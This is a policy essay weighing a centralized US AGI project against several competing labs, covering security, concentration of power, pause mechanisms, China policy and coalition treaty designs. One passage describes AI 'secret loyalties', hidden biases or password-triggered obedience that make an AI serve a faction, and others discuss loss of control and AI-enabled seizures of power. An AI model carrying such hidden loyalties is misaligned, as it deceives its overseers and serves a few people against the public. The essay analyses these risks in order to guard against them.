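A single project would have fewer security systems that could fail, and the government could spend more on each. One commenter on Davidson and Hadshar illustrated this with rough numbers. If a thief has a 50 percent chance of breaking into a single national project, and the same chance against each of three separate labs, the chance of getting into at least one of the labs is 88 percent. If the thief has to divide the effort and has only a one-in-three chance against each lab, the chance of getting into at least one is still 70 percent. For the three labs together to be as safe as the single project, each would have to keep the thief's chance down to about 21 percent.

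The calculation assumes that every lab has a model equally worth stealing, which the commenter admitted was unrealistic. Hadshar and Davidson answered that several labs need only be secure enough, not as secure as a single lab would be. They expected the government to be able to bring two to five labs to the fourth level of the five-level security scale, and perhaps to the fifth.

They also expect a national project to attract earlier and more determined attacks. A reader objected that a model with the same abilities is equally worth stealing no matter who built it. The reply was that a government decision to combine everything would itself persuade Beijing that AGI mattered more than anything else. A crash program might also employ far more people than the labs it replaced, giving a foreign intelligence service more people to recruit. For example, three labs with 100 employees each might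 become a project with 1,000.

Merging AI development into one government-run project is more likely to keep AI from terrorists and small states than from China, which has the skill to attack a well-guarded project and would have more reason to try. That weakens one of Aschenbrenner's main arguments for the Project, since he wants the state to take charge largely to stop Chinese theft.

### How a few officials could escape the checks on them

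Forethought opposes centralizing AGI development mainly because it would concentrate power. A single project would have more resources than any lab it replaced. No competitor would force it to sell its best systems, so everyone else would have to make do with weaker AI. It would also be closer to the White House than several companies could be, because they would have to share the president's attention.

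Aschenbrenner fears that AI would free dictators from depending on people who might refuse an order. It could do the same for elected officials who want to break the law or stay in office after losing an election. Control of the only advanced AI could let them escape the usual checks roughly as follows:

1. AI takes over the work of analysts, administrators and eventually soldiers.
2. Secrecy rules prevent Congress, judges and the press from finding out what the AI is doing.
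3. The officials in charge use it for legal strategy, surveillance and propaganda, while their opponents have nothing as good.
4. A court rules against the officials or the voters reject them, but nobody can enforce the decision.

The officials could carry out a coup without announcing it or even planning it from the start. They could begin with an emergency measure that seemed reasonable and then find that nobody could reverse it.

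A smaller group could also seize power without the president's knowledge. Davidson and Hadshar worry about "secret loyalties", meaning hidden biases that make an AI serve its developers or some faction among them. An AI that advised most of the government might subtly favor that faction's interests, or obey it when someone entered a secret password. If several labs had similar expertise, outsiders would have a better chance of noticing these loyalties. But Davidson and Hadshar admit that competition could also make secret loyalties easier to install, because a chief executive could use the race as an excuse to skip the necessary checks.

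Keeping several labs would not prevent every seizure of power. Barnett and Scher (2025) reply in the MIRI report *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* that private development could also lead to massive inequality, and that someone seeking power could still use methods such as extortion. They consider the overall effect on the distribution of power unclear. Several labs offer real protection only if they are roughly equal, since a lab that is far behind could not detect or resist what the leader was doing.

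Lawmakers could try to limit a single project's power by design. One suggestion in the comments is that the project do only pretraining and safety testing, then pass its models to more than five private companies that would adapt and sell them. The rules would bar the project from charging monopoly prices, lobbying politicians or using its AI to influence the public. However, these limits would depend on the government continuing to follow its own rules. It might lose nothing by dropping a safeguard, unlike a company, which loses customers to a competitor when it stops serving them. Forethought had seen no plan that would stop a project from ignoring the limits once it was powerful enough to do so.

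Davidson and Hadshar conclude that centralizing is probably bad overall, but they are very uncertain and think nobody should be confident that it would be good. They would rather improve both options than campaign for either.

The paper's conclusion depends partly on its estimate that misaligned AI has a less than 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, which is lower than many people fear. Someone who puts the chance at 50 percent could accept everything the paper says about coups and still prefer one lab, if one lab would be much better at keeping AI under control. The paper argues that even then the case is unclear, because a national project might make the race with China worse.

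Other readers thought the character of the government mattered more than the number of labs. One expected President Trump to put someone in charge who would neither understand nor care about the dangers.

### A project that could stop

The best argument for a single project is that one organization is easier to stop than several. Leading AI companies have said they will pause if their models reach certain dangerous capabilities, but each has a reason to weaken that promise if a competitor keeps going. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that Anthropic's policy explicitly let the company lower its safeguards if a less cautious developer was overtaking it. A national project could apply one set of thresholds for pausing to all frontier development in the country, and no American company could gain by ignoring them.

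Barnett and Scher similarly think a merger might make it simpler to halt dangerous AI development in the United States, because there would be fewer developers to coordinate. They want governments to build an "off switch" that could halt such development worldwide. But they still oppose a national project. They compare it with three other scenarios and rate four dangers in each, including "bad lock-in", in which a harmful arrangement such as a global dictatorship becomes permanent.

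| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Bad lock-in |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Private labs with little regulation | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| US national project | High | Low | High | High |
| Rivals deter each other by threatening sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |
| Global halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |

In Barnett and Scher's judgment, a national project would do far more than private labs to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists, but it would be no better at keeping AI under control and would make war and permanent dictatorship more likely. They rate the risk of losing control as high in both cases because they assume the project would be racing. A project that didn't have to race might do better, but neither Aschenbrenner nor the Commission proposed one.

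Hastings-Woodhouse asks how a national project could be made less dangerous, without taking a position on whether to centralize. Under this proposal, any member of the technical staff could halt a training run at once, much as any worker at a Toyota factory can stop the production line. Longer pauses would need approval from more senior people, and a civilian board of technical experts would make the final decision. Congress would authorize the board to forbid risky steps. By contrast, the physicists who took part in the government's 1945 deliberations over using the atomic bomb could only advise.

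The board would have to approve each major stage, such as starting pretraining or letting a new model help with research. Before each vote, the technical teams would present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the next step's risk is acceptably low. A separate team would estimate the chance of catastrophe, so that people who wanted to proceed would not be judging the danger of their own plans. The board would also limit how much AI could speed up the project's research, because research that ran 30 times as fast might take people 30 times as many hours to review.

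This would be a much more cautious organization than any AI company in 2026. But Hastings-Woodhouse acknowledges that researchers can't yet write a full safety case for models much more advanced than those of 2025, so a project that followed the rules would probably have to pause. Pausing might be right, but it would defeat the purpose of a project meant to reach AGI first. A government worried about China would face great pressure to change the rules.

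The proposal does less to protect against the people at the top. It calls for a plan in case a group inside the project attempts a coup, possibly including an emergency shutdown or military intervention. That could work against a rogue manager or scientist, but if the president led the coup, the military would have to act against its own commander in chief. The proposal suggests modeling the board on nuclear safety agencies whose members the president nominates and the Senate confirms, so a president with a loyal Senate could eventually fill the board with allies. Hastings-Woodhouse says concentration of power deserves serious attention but leaves it outside the scope of the paper.

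### Whether a merger is inevitable

Some people who dislike a national project still support planning one because they think it will happen eventually and would be better done early and carefully. Forethought agrees that planning early would make sense if a merger were inevitable, but rejects three common reasons for thinking it is.

Rising training costs are likely to reduce the number of labs that can afford to build AGI, but not necessarily to one. If building AGI costs each company $1 trillion and the total revenue is $3 trillion, two companies can split the revenue and both make a profit. American antitrust law also works against monopolies.

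The second reason is that the leading lab might use AI to improve its own AI until nobody could compete. Davidson and Hadshar take this danger seriously, but think regulators could prevent it by requiring the leader to sell cheap access to models nearly as good as its best. Regulators could also make it sell rivals the weights of any model trained with a tenth as much effective compute as its best one, which would limit how far ahead it could get.

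Finally, national security might force the government to step in. The paper predicts heavy government involvement, but says it could come through contracts and partnerships. One commenter agreed that Washington would take control of AGI without merging the labs. Officials could ask a company to keep them informed about important decisions, and the company would understand that they could take more drastic action if it refused.

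Military history offers some support for the view that a government can control weapons without controlling the general technologies behind them. The United States keeps the designs of its submarines and bombers secret without owning the industries that make steel, engines and electricity. The government controls an unusually large share of the work on nuclear weapons. The less work it takes to turn a general model into a weapon, the more AGI would resemble nuclear weapons rather than electricity. If a model could plan and carry out a devastating cyberattack by itself, the government would have a much stronger reason to control the model directly.

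### The Manhattan Project as a model

Officials have nevertheless made the nuclear comparison. Energy Secretary Chris Wright called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" in February 2025. Angry Planet's *Which Way to Armageddon?* quotes a post in which his department called AI "the next Manhattan Project" and promised the United States would win.

Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, argues that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy. She finds one of them partly useful. Like an American president, who can order a nuclear launch without anyone else's consent, the head of an AI company has an enormous responsibility, because that person can release a model that might eventually harm millions of people. But a nuclear missile kills directly and within minutes, whereas a released model does harm later, when people misuse it. Nuclear history has nothing comparable to the release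 of a powerful product that almost anyone can use and improve.

The comparison of presidents with chief executives also gives a reason to worry about a national project. Polling that Gibbons cites found that most Americans are uncomfortable with the president's sole authority over nuclear weapons, and members of Congress have proposed limits on it. Moving AI from several chief executives to one project under the president would put one person in command of both nuclear weapons and AI. Gibbons wants the government to have more time to deal with the dangers of advanced AI, and a crash program would make that harder.

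The historian Adam Tooze criticizes the Manhattan Project analogy as too comforting. In Caixin's *No, the AI Race Is Not Today's "Manhattan Project"* (2026), he argues that mentioning Los Alamos makes the situation sound serious and urgent but sanitizes it. AI has enormous geopolitical effects, but the government did not start it and does not have it safely under control. It came from private companies and the technical and commercial logic behind search engines and advertising.

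The Manhattan Project is poor evidence that merging private AGI efforts would speed up development. As a commenter on Davidson and Hadshar observed, it had hardly any existing Western bomb effort to take over. A national AGI project would have to reorganize a large industry that is already moving fast.

Common Dreams, an American progressive news site, notes that secrecy in the wartime project suppressed the atomic scientists' objections to military use of their work. Hastings-Woodhouse's plan to allow anonymous dissent and protect whistleblowers is meant to prevent this, but it would be hard to maintain if staff could not discuss their work outside the project.

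### Washington and the labs in 2026

Despite talk of a Manhattan Project, the US government in 2026 relied mainly on contracts and voluntary promises. The Genesis Mission used AI for scientific research and left the leading AI companies in private hands. The Pentagon was an increasingly important customer. *A Pentagon Memo Called It an "Arms Race." That Was the Point* (Singh, 2026) describes a January memorandum that ordered the military to become an "AI-first" fighting force and to design systems so that it could replace components as quickly as commercial companies do. That aim gives the Pentagon good reason to want several suppliers.

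A few weeks later, the Pentagon got into a dispute with one of them, Anthropic, over military use of its models. Anthropic's terms prohibited using the models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon wanted to be free to use them for any lawful purpose. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act against the company or to label it a risk to the military's supply chain, but Anthropic refused. At the end of February, Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, the Pentagon announced the supply-chain label, and OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon. Anthropic sued, and in March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the government's measures. In April, an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation while the case continued.

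The dispute shows the value and the limits of having several labs. A private company could refuse the government, explain its reasons publicly and sue, whereas the director of a national project who did the same would probably be replaced. But the government could turn to another supplier within hours, so Anthropic's refusal did not leave the military without advanced AI. Companies can restrain a government much more effectively if they agree on the same limits, and competition for contracts makes such agreement harder.

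The White House took a friendlier approach on September 29, when Trump and six AI companies, including Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI, signed a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (Open Magazine, 2026) reports that the audits are to include outside ones and that the White House was considering whether to make the commitments legally binding.

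Trump and technology leaders have signed an accord on superintelligence that the administration prefers to call "morally binding" (Webindia123, *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence*, 2026). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

The accord includes some of the tools that Hastings-Woodhouse recommends, but relies on much weaker institutions to use them. Auditors can be useful, especially if companies publish the auditors' findings. However, a company's board answers to its shareholders and has to consider what competitors will do if it delays a model. The accord gives the government no power to stop a company that decides to go ahead, so it does not provide even supervision.

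### Public ownership without China

Calls for much stronger government control now also come from the left. Ackerman wants to seize the AI companies because he thinks their owners have a weapon of mass destruction and will use it to destroy jobs and freedom. He describes this as a question of sovereignty, in which the public must prevail over a few very rich people, and his argument does not involve beating China.

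Ackerman would use the Defense Production Act to take control. After some readers mistook his proposal for a bailout, and one pointed out that France paid industry huge sums when it nationalized companies in the 1980s, he clarified that he would pay the owners nothing. He also attacks a bill that Anthropic drafted. By his account, it would let regulators block a model only if the model could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage.

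Ackerman objects that nobody elected the people who control AI, and Aschenbrenner makes much the same complaint about chief executives. The objection is strong, but the Defense Production Act gives its powers to the president. Unless Congress created an independent owner, seizing the companies would give control of them to the executive branch, including the security agencies whose ties with AI companies Ackerman dislikes. Public ownership would remove the profit motive but leave the danger that Davidson and Hadshar describe.

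Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a Washington think tank, opposes government control on free-market grounds. His book *Permissionless Innovation* (2014) argues that people should generally be free to try new technologies without asking officials first, and that anyone who wants to restrict a technology should have to show that it will do serious harm. On this view, nationalization would be a mistake whether it was meant to beat China or protect workers, because it would replace many competing experiments with one official plan.

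Davidson and Hadshar share some of Thierer's concern about lost innovation, but this objection matters less to people who expect AGI to escape human control. They would welcome slower progress, and many would accept a less inventive industry to get it.

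## Whether an alliance of democracies is a fair aim or a hostile one

The danger that an American project would give a few officials unchecked power also bears on the third premise of the race argument, that a Chinese win would be far worse than an American one. The premise compares two outcomes, so supporting it requires evidence about what an American win would lead to, as well as evidence about how the Chinese Communist Party treats the people it rules.

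### The case against the Party

The Chinese Communist Party has governed China alone since 1949, and no court or election can remove it. From 2017 it held, by most estimates, a million or more Uyghurs and other Muslims in camps in Xinjiang without trial. In 2022 the UN human rights office concluded that China's treatment of them may amount to crimes against humanity. In 2020 Beijing imposed a national security law on Hong Kong that ended organized opposition there. In 2024 a Hong Kong court sentenced 45 pro-democracy politicians and activists to between four and ten years in prison over an unofficial primary election.

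Anthropic argues in *2028* that technology already extends this kind of rule. Security agencies in Xinjiang combine facial recognition, biometric data and monitoring of communications, which allows repression on a scale that human agents could not manage alone. Amodei expects much worse from powerful AI. It might read all the world's electronic communications and list everyone who disagrees with the government, including people who have never said so. An AI agent that had known someone for years could gradually shape that person's opinions. If Aschenbrenner is also right about obedient robot soldiers, mutiny, mass protest and the other ways dictatorships usually end might stop working.

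Amodei thinks China could use AI to repress its own people even if it never conquered anyone. Several powers might have equally good AI and each use it this way, as in George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*.

That is a frightening possibility, but an American lead would do little to prevent it. Beijing doesn't need the world's best AI to repress its own citizens, and in late 2026 Chinese labs were only months behind. An American lead would help people in China only if the United States used it to make Beijing change. Amodei has something like this in mind. He wants democratic intelligence services to "disrupt and degrade autocracies from the inside", and thinks a dominant coalition could limit what autocracies do with AI. He also raises, without quite adopting, the view that people cannot accept autocracy as a form of government once powerful AI exists. Chinese leaders could reasonably read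 this as a plan to end Party rule. Many people would welcome an end to it, but that is a hostile aim toward a government whose cooperation Amodei also wants.

A Chinese lead might also spread repression abroad. Anthropic says China's exports of surveillance technology have already helped autocrats elsewhere stifle dissent. In ChinAI, Ding replies that Americans once wrongly expected the internet to make China and Iran democratic, and he sees little reason to expect Chinese software to make free countries authoritarian. Ding is probably right about ordinary exports, but his argument is weaker if China gains a decisive advantage, because it could then impose its wishes on other countries whether or not they bought its technology.

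### Autocratic or aggressive

Current Affairs' *AI and Nationalism Are a Deadly Combination*, a 2026 reply to Amodei, rejects the comparison between democracies and autocracies because a government can be cruel to its own people without threatening anyone else. The essay compares the aggressiveness of the United States and China instead, and argues that the United States is more aggressive. It cites the Vietnam War, the overthrow of foreign governments, the wars after September 11 and, under Trump, the capture of Venezuela's president and the threats to seize Greenland. It concludes that China, despite its lack of political freedom, is much more trustworthy abroad than the United States.

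China has not fought a major war since it invaded Vietnam in 1979, while the United States has fought several. But the essay omits China's threats against Taiwan and its pressure on its neighbors in the South China Sea. China also had far less power to intervene overseas for most of that time, so its restraint is weak evidence of what it would do with overwhelming power.

The distinction between autocratic and aggressive governments also breaks down if one country gains a decisive advantage, because everyone else would then be at its mercy, much as its own citizens are now. The most relevant evidence is how each government treats people who can't resist it, which means the Uyghurs for China and foreigners, who have no vote and few constitutional rights, for the United States. The United States has held some men at Guantánamo Bay for two decades without trial. By this test the gap between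 the two governments is narrower than the words "democracy" and "autocracy" suggest, though the Party's record is still worse, partly because Americans have ways to correct their government. In 2008 the Supreme Court ruled that the Guantánamo prisoners could challenge their detention, which nobody in a Xinjiang camp could do.

Current Affairs also objects to the word "entente", the name of one of the two alliance systems that turned an assassination in Sarajevo into World War I. The magazine would rather strengthen the United Nations and have it regulate AI, but it doesn't explain how the UN could do this when the United States and China can each veto any Security Council action.

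### If American checks fail

How much better an American win would be depends on what kind of country the United States was by then. Amodei compares the AI arsenals of democracies to an immune system, which protects the body but sometimes attacks it. In a policy essay of June 2026, Amodei proposed several protections:

- Courts or a legal panel could switch off autonomous weapons that were carrying out unlawful orders.
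- The law would forbid the use of fully autonomous weapons inside the United States.
- Agencies could no longer buy Americans' personal data from companies and analyze it in bulk.
- Anyone facing government action, such as a prosecution, would have access to AI at least as good as the government used in the case.

These ideas are sensible, but the government would have to accept limits on itself, and in February the Pentagon had fought Anthropic over two of the same subjects, domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. ChinaTalk's *China Reacts to Anthropic-DoW* quotes one view of the dispute, that idealists like Anthropic are "destined to be crushed under the wheels of power". The Decoder notes that some critics also doubt Anthropic's consistency, pointing to its partnership with Palantir, a data company that helps the US immigration service track migrants.

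Some people think even a lasting dictatorship would be better than extinction, because a dictatorship might end. China changed greatly after Mao died in 1976, and few people who live under the Party today would rather be dead. Advocates of racing can answer that AI might remove every way out. The disagreement matters because racing trades one danger for another. Let *w* be the amount by which racing lowers the chance of a Chinese win, and suppose the United States wins instead. Let *c* and *a* be the chances that a Chinese or an American win ends in lasting dictatorship, *h* the harm of such a dictatorship as a fraction of the harm of extinction, and *x* the extra risk of extinction from racing. Racing is worthwhile only if

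*w* × (*c* − *a*) × *h* > *x*.

Suppose racing cuts the chance of a Chinese win from 40 to 10 percent. Suppose also that a Chinese win has a 90 percent chance of ending in lasting dictatorship, an American win has a 30 percent chance, and dictatorship is half as bad as extinction. Racing is then worth up to 9 percentage points of extra extinction risk, or 4.5 points if the chance of dictatorship after an American win is 60 percent. Both limits double for someone who thinks lasting dictatorship is as bad as extinction. So a person can be certain that a Chinese win would be worse and still find the race too dangerous.

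### Who speaks for everyone else

People in Brazil or Nigeria might reasonably object to permanent dominance by either the United States or China. They can't vote in American elections, and they would have no control over their future under a ruler they could never remove, even a kind one.

Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) describes how such dominance could arise without anyone planning it. The board of the first AGI project decides what values and instructions to give the system, and how to interpret them when they are unclear. If an intelligence explosion then gives the project a decisive advantage, the board could choose whether to hand power back. Forethought considers this scenario likely enough to plan for, and would prefer a coalition of democracies to control the project rather than one country or the whole world.

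Part of Forethought's argument is about how many people would have a say. Moving from one ruler to a hundred million represented citizens raises that number by eight orders of magnitude, while extending representation from hundreds of millions to all 8 billion people on Earth adds only about one more. Forethought also cites a survey of 24 countries in which 64 percent of people thought rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern, compared with only 31 percent in the countries most likely to join the coalition.

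The arithmetic is a reason to share power with somebody, but a poor reason to leave out most of humanity. The excluded billions need some member of the coalition to share their interests, and rich countries might easily agree on terms that suited only rich countries. Forethought is more persuasive on the practical point that the United States would probably refuse a world government in which it had 4 percent of the votes, and might then build AGI alone.

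An alliance led by one state may not even represent its members. On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, with no exception for allies. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that the company turned both models off for all its customers to make sure it complied. The government lifted the controls on June 30, according to Global Trade Alert's *U.S. Administration suspends foreign access to Anthropic’s Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Those 18 days were discouraging for a British or Japanese official wondering what a junior partner in an entente could count on.

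### Three charges of xenophobia

Someone who calls the race argument xenophobic may mean that its advocates are hostile to Chinese people, that their language carelessly conflates Chinese people with their government, or that their policies hurt Chinese researchers regardless of intent. Evidence for one of these charges may not support another.

The advocates' main texts give little support to the charge of hostile intent. Amodei writes that he greatly admires the Chinese people and supports China's dissidents, and Anthropic says in *2028* that it does not seek to undermine the interests or ingenuity of the Chinese people. Such disclaimers are easy to make, and Amodei's argument is better evidence. His reasons would apply to any one-party government with advanced AI and a surveillance state, and he ranks democracies second on his list of dangers. Even Current Affairs, which is scathing about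 Amodei, accuses him of nationalism but not of hating anyone.

Careless language is easier to find, though not everywhere. Aschenbrenner's warning that "the torch of liberty will not survive Xi getting AGI first" is melodramatic, but it names a ruler. In Senate testimony, Anthropic's Chhabra (2025) accused the CCP of seeking "run-the-table dominance" over critical technologies, which is a sweeping claim but at least limits the accusation to the Party.

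*2028* is usually careful too, yet it divides the future between AI led by democracies and AI led by authoritarian regimes. Ding objects that real products don't divide this way. Perplexity, an American company, lets its subscribers use a model from China's Moonshot, and once offered a version of DeepSeek's R1 that it had retrained to remove the censorship. Calling Chinese models authoritarian AI attributes the Party's politics to everything Chinese engineers make. *Anthropic's Push Against Chinese AI Is Driven by Anxiety* (2026), published in China's official Science and Technology Daily, treated *2028* as an attack on the country's AI development and complained that Anthropic had not called for dialogue. That complaint is unfair, since *2028* supports talks with Chinese experts on safety.

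*Situational Awareness* has also drawn complaints about whom it leaves out. It opens by saying that perhaps a few hundred people, most of them in San Francisco and the AI labs, can see what is coming, and that the world will soon "wake up". One reader, who doubts that AGI is near, compared this to how conspiracy theorists talk, because it lets an author dismiss opponents as asleep instead of answering them. The same reader thought the essays ignored Europe, portrayed China as able only to steal American discoveries, and risked driving researchers from other countries away from AI safety. The criticism of the tone is fair, but it doesn't refute the forecasts. The complaint about China goes too far, because Aschenbrenner says that China might outbuild the United States.

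### Anthropic's ownership rule

We can test all three charges against one decision by Anthropic. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025), published on September 4, extended its existing ban on customers in China to Chinese-controlled companies anywhere in the world. The ban covers any company more than 50 percent owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in an unsupported region. Daily Tribune (2025) quotes a description of it as the first formal, public ban of its kind by a major American AI company.

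Anthropic's rule is based on who owns a company, so it doesn't discriminate by ethnicity or citizenship. A Chinese engineer at a French bank could still use Claude, while an American at a Chinese-owned firm in Singapore could not. Anthropic says the law can force such firms to share data or help the intelligence services, whatever their employees would prefer. China's 2017 intelligence law does require organizations to assist the state's intelligence work. Anthropic also feared distillation. *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities* (Townsend, 2026) reports that three US security agencies warned about it a year later. The rule is blunt, since it treats a toy maker the same as an arms supplier, and it protects Anthropic's business. But it isn't good evidence of hostility to Chinese people.

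The announcement's language is less careful. It refers to "adversarial nations like China", and a nation includes its people.

Shunyu Yao, a physicist who had studied at Tsinghua University in Beijing, was then working at Anthropic on training Claude. He soon left and now works at Google DeepMind. In *My infant year as an AI researcher* (Yao, 2025), he attributes about 40 percent of his decision to leave to Anthropic's "anti-china statements", especially the description of China as an adversarial nation. The other 60 percent, he says, mostly involved internal matters he couldn't discuss. He also believed most of his colleagues would disagree with describing China that way.

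Anthropic's attitude to China was only one of Yao's reasons for leaving, and his departure doesn't show that the company treated him badly. But a phrase in its rule helped drive away a researcher who was improving its models. The phrase was unnecessary, because "companies subject to Chinese government control" would have described the same customers.

### Spies and suspects

Harm to Chinese researchers is the most serious of the three charges, because it can happen without malice and the security worry behind it is real. In July 2026, former officials told the House Intelligence Committee that US agencies had not kept pace with China's efforts to steal technology (DiMolfetta 2026, *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress*). By November, AI companies were recruiting from US intelligence services to protect themselves (Constantin 2026, *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight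 state espionage*).

The Indian newspaper Mathrubhumi (2026) reports that Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic over safety in September, said he is 90 percent sure there are Chinese spies in both OpenAI and Anthropic. In Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he also describes what sometimes feels like "excessive paranoia of China", which he says helps people justify pushing ahead. These views are compatible, because spies are a reason to guard the labs even if people can also use them as an excuse to race.

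Suspicion can also fall on the wrong people. In 1950 the US government revoked the security clearance of Qian Xuesen, a Chinese rocket scientist who had helped found the Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California, because it suspected him of being a communist. It held him under partial house arrest for five years and then let him go to China, where he led the development of the country's missiles. In 2018 the Justice Department began the China Initiative, a campaign against economic espionage that prosecuted a number of academics, and ended it in 2022 after complaints of bias. The official who closed it thought its prosecutors had acted on genuine security concerns, but acknowledged that it had created a harmful perception that the department treated people with ties to China differently.

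A national AGI project would raise the same problem on a larger scale. Many researchers at American labs are Chinese citizens, and Aschenbrenner's Project would subject its staff to extreme vetting. The order of June 2026 went further and excluded people based on citizenship alone. It covered Anthropic's own non-citizen employees, as Fortune (2026) reported, so a Canadian who had helped build Mythos 5 could not use it. In *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*, Khawam and Schnabel (2026) argue that labs should vet people according to the risk they pose instead of shutting out foreigners. That would be fairer and probably safer, since Aldrich Ames and Robert Hanssen, two of the most damaging spies in American history, were born in the United States.

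### The Party and the people

Advocates of racing answer the charge of xenophobia by saying that their target is the Chinese Communist Party, not the Chinese people. This is a good answer on intent, and it largely holds for a rule about who controls a company, but it holds less well for individuals. China's 2017 intelligence law applies to citizens as well as organizations, so a lab that applied Anthropic's reasoning about legal pressure to its staff would treat every employee with a Chinese passport as a suspect because of what their government might do.

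The reply also doesn't cover everyone the policy would harm. The entente strategy withholds the benefits of AI, which are supposed to include cures for diseases, from countries that refuse its terms. Amodei observes that the Chinese people have no voice in what their government does. That is a reason not to blame them for it, but it also makes it harder to justify denying them medicine until their government gives in. An embargo on chips that could run weapons or surveillance systems is easier to defend, although it would also slow down hospitals and schools.

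### Designs for a fairer coalition

Amodei's June 2026 essay softens the entente. Each member would keep full authority over its own affairs. Countries that are not natural allies could join if they met the coalition's standards, and ideally the whole world would join. Members would have to reject AI-powered repression and adopt safeguards like the ones he proposes for the United States. He doesn't say who would judge whether members had done so, or what would happen if the United States failed to.

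Forethought has tried to write such rules. Its *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) argues that the Manhattan Project is a poor model because people will use AGI mainly for commerce, and suggests Intelsat instead. The United States and other countries founded Intelsat in 1964 to own and run a global system of communications satellites. The United States began with 61 percent of the votes under a temporary agreement and lost its majority when a permanent one took effect in 1973.

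Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* adapts this into a draft treaty. The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Members would ban large training runs outside the project unless the project approved them, and would renegotiate the whole arrangement within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. Voting power would depend on ownership, but companies could buy only non-voting shares.

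| Owner | Share |
| --- | --- |
| United States | 52% |
| The eight other founders together | 15% |
| All countries in good standing | 10% |
| For sale to other members and to companies | 23% |

The United States could settle ordinary questions alone. Major decisions would need two-thirds of the votes and the consent of two-thirds of the founders. These would include which company builds the AGI, when to release a model, whether to exclude a country, and how to constrain the AI's basic instructions so that it is not loyal to any single country or person. The United States could block any of these decisions but could not make them alone.

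That balance could be lost if companies bought the entire 23 percent, because the United States would then hold 52 of the 77 shares that still carried votes, slightly more than two-thirds. Unless the treaty capped the US vote, the only remaining check would be that five other founders had to agree. That requirement appears in Forethought's summary but not in its draft treaty.

A president could ignore voting rules, so Forethought adds physical safeguards. Half the project's computing power would be outside the United States, each founding country would hold only part of the encrypted model weights, and the leaders of every founding country could shut down the data centers. These safeguards would protect allies better than any promise in Aschenbrenner's or Amodei's plans. Forethought suspects that the US government would refuse the shutdown switches, and offers a weaker version in which each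 founding country could destroy only its own chips.

Countries that did not join but followed the rules would get a share of the profits, access to some models, and a promise that the project would not use AI to violate their sovereignty. The founding countries have about 9 percent of the world's population, and Forethought concedes that its plan underrepresents most of humanity, but argues that this is perhaps the best the United States would accept. The note's author has since become less sure that an international project is desirable at all, partly because they now think the intelligence explosion is more likely to be modest.

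China could join the coalition, but not as a founder. It would have to give up independent frontier training and accept an American veto over every major decision. The Soviet Union faced a milder version of this choice over satellites. It stayed out of Intelsat and in 1971 set up a rival, Intersputnik. That did the United States little harm, but if China responded the same way, it would create the second AGI project that the coalition would exist to prevent.

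## What the race argument does to safety policy

The argument that China must not win affects American politicians' domestic AI policy long before any coalition signs a treaty. Some critics think it is self-defeating for safety advocates to use this argument, because it gives their opponents the best argument against safety rules. An official who believes that coming second to China would be a catastrophe will see any rule that delays American companies by a few months as reckless.

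Two speakers at a conference in September 2025 used the race argument for opposite purposes. According to Axios' *Race with China divides AI leaders, policymakers* (2025), Amodei said that selling advanced chips to China was "mortgaging our future as a country", and Senator Ted Cruz said that the United States had to prioritize beating China over regulating AI. Each could make his case without disputing the other's premise. Samm Sacks, of the think tank New America, told Transformer about an open secret in Washington: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done."

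### From a sales pitch to chip controls

OpenAI co-founder Sam Altman was among the first to use the argument. The New Yorker, cited by Transformer, reported that he warned American intelligence officials in 2017 about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said OpenAI would need billions of dollars from the government to compete with it. One official later concluded that "it was just being used as a sales pitch". Analysts still could not find such a project in 2026. OpenAI was a nonprofit in 2017, and its stated purpose was to make AI safe and widely beneficial, so safety advocates can't blame the race argument entirely on companies with products to sell.

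Companies soon cited competition with China to argue against regulation as well. In April 2018 Mark Zuckerberg testified to the Senate about Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had obtained the data of millions of Facebook users without their consent. He warned that restricting American innovation in areas such as facial recognition would let Chinese competitors get ahead. Hardly anyone in Washington was talking about AGI at the time, so Zuckerberg didn't need AI safety advocates to give him the argument.

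Safety-minded groups gained influence later, mostly through grants and appointments. Open Philanthropy, a foundation backed by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, works on global catastrophic risks. It funded RAND, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, and a fellowship that placed AI specialists in federal agencies and congressional offices. According to a WIRED report that Transformer relies on, several people who had overlapped at CSET and the White House science office did the key work on the October 2022 chip controls. One was Jason Matheny, who had researched existential risk at Oxford. Two others, Tarun Chhabra and Ben Buchanan, became White House technology advisers, and Chhabra later joined Anthropic.

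People with little interest in existential risk wanted the controls too. In 2021 Eric Schmidt's national commission recommended tighter limits on exports of chip-making equipment and a fivefold increase in Pentagon spending on AI. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* emphasizes the role of Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, who linked advanced computing to national security in a speech shortly before the controls. The Commerce Department justified the controls largely by citing China's military. The overlap at CSET shows that people worried about AGI had access to power, but Biden might have imposed similar controls without them. Their ideas probably mattered more after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. According to Transformer, it became popular in policy circles to think that AGI was imminent, would arrive suddenly and would give one country lasting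 dominance.

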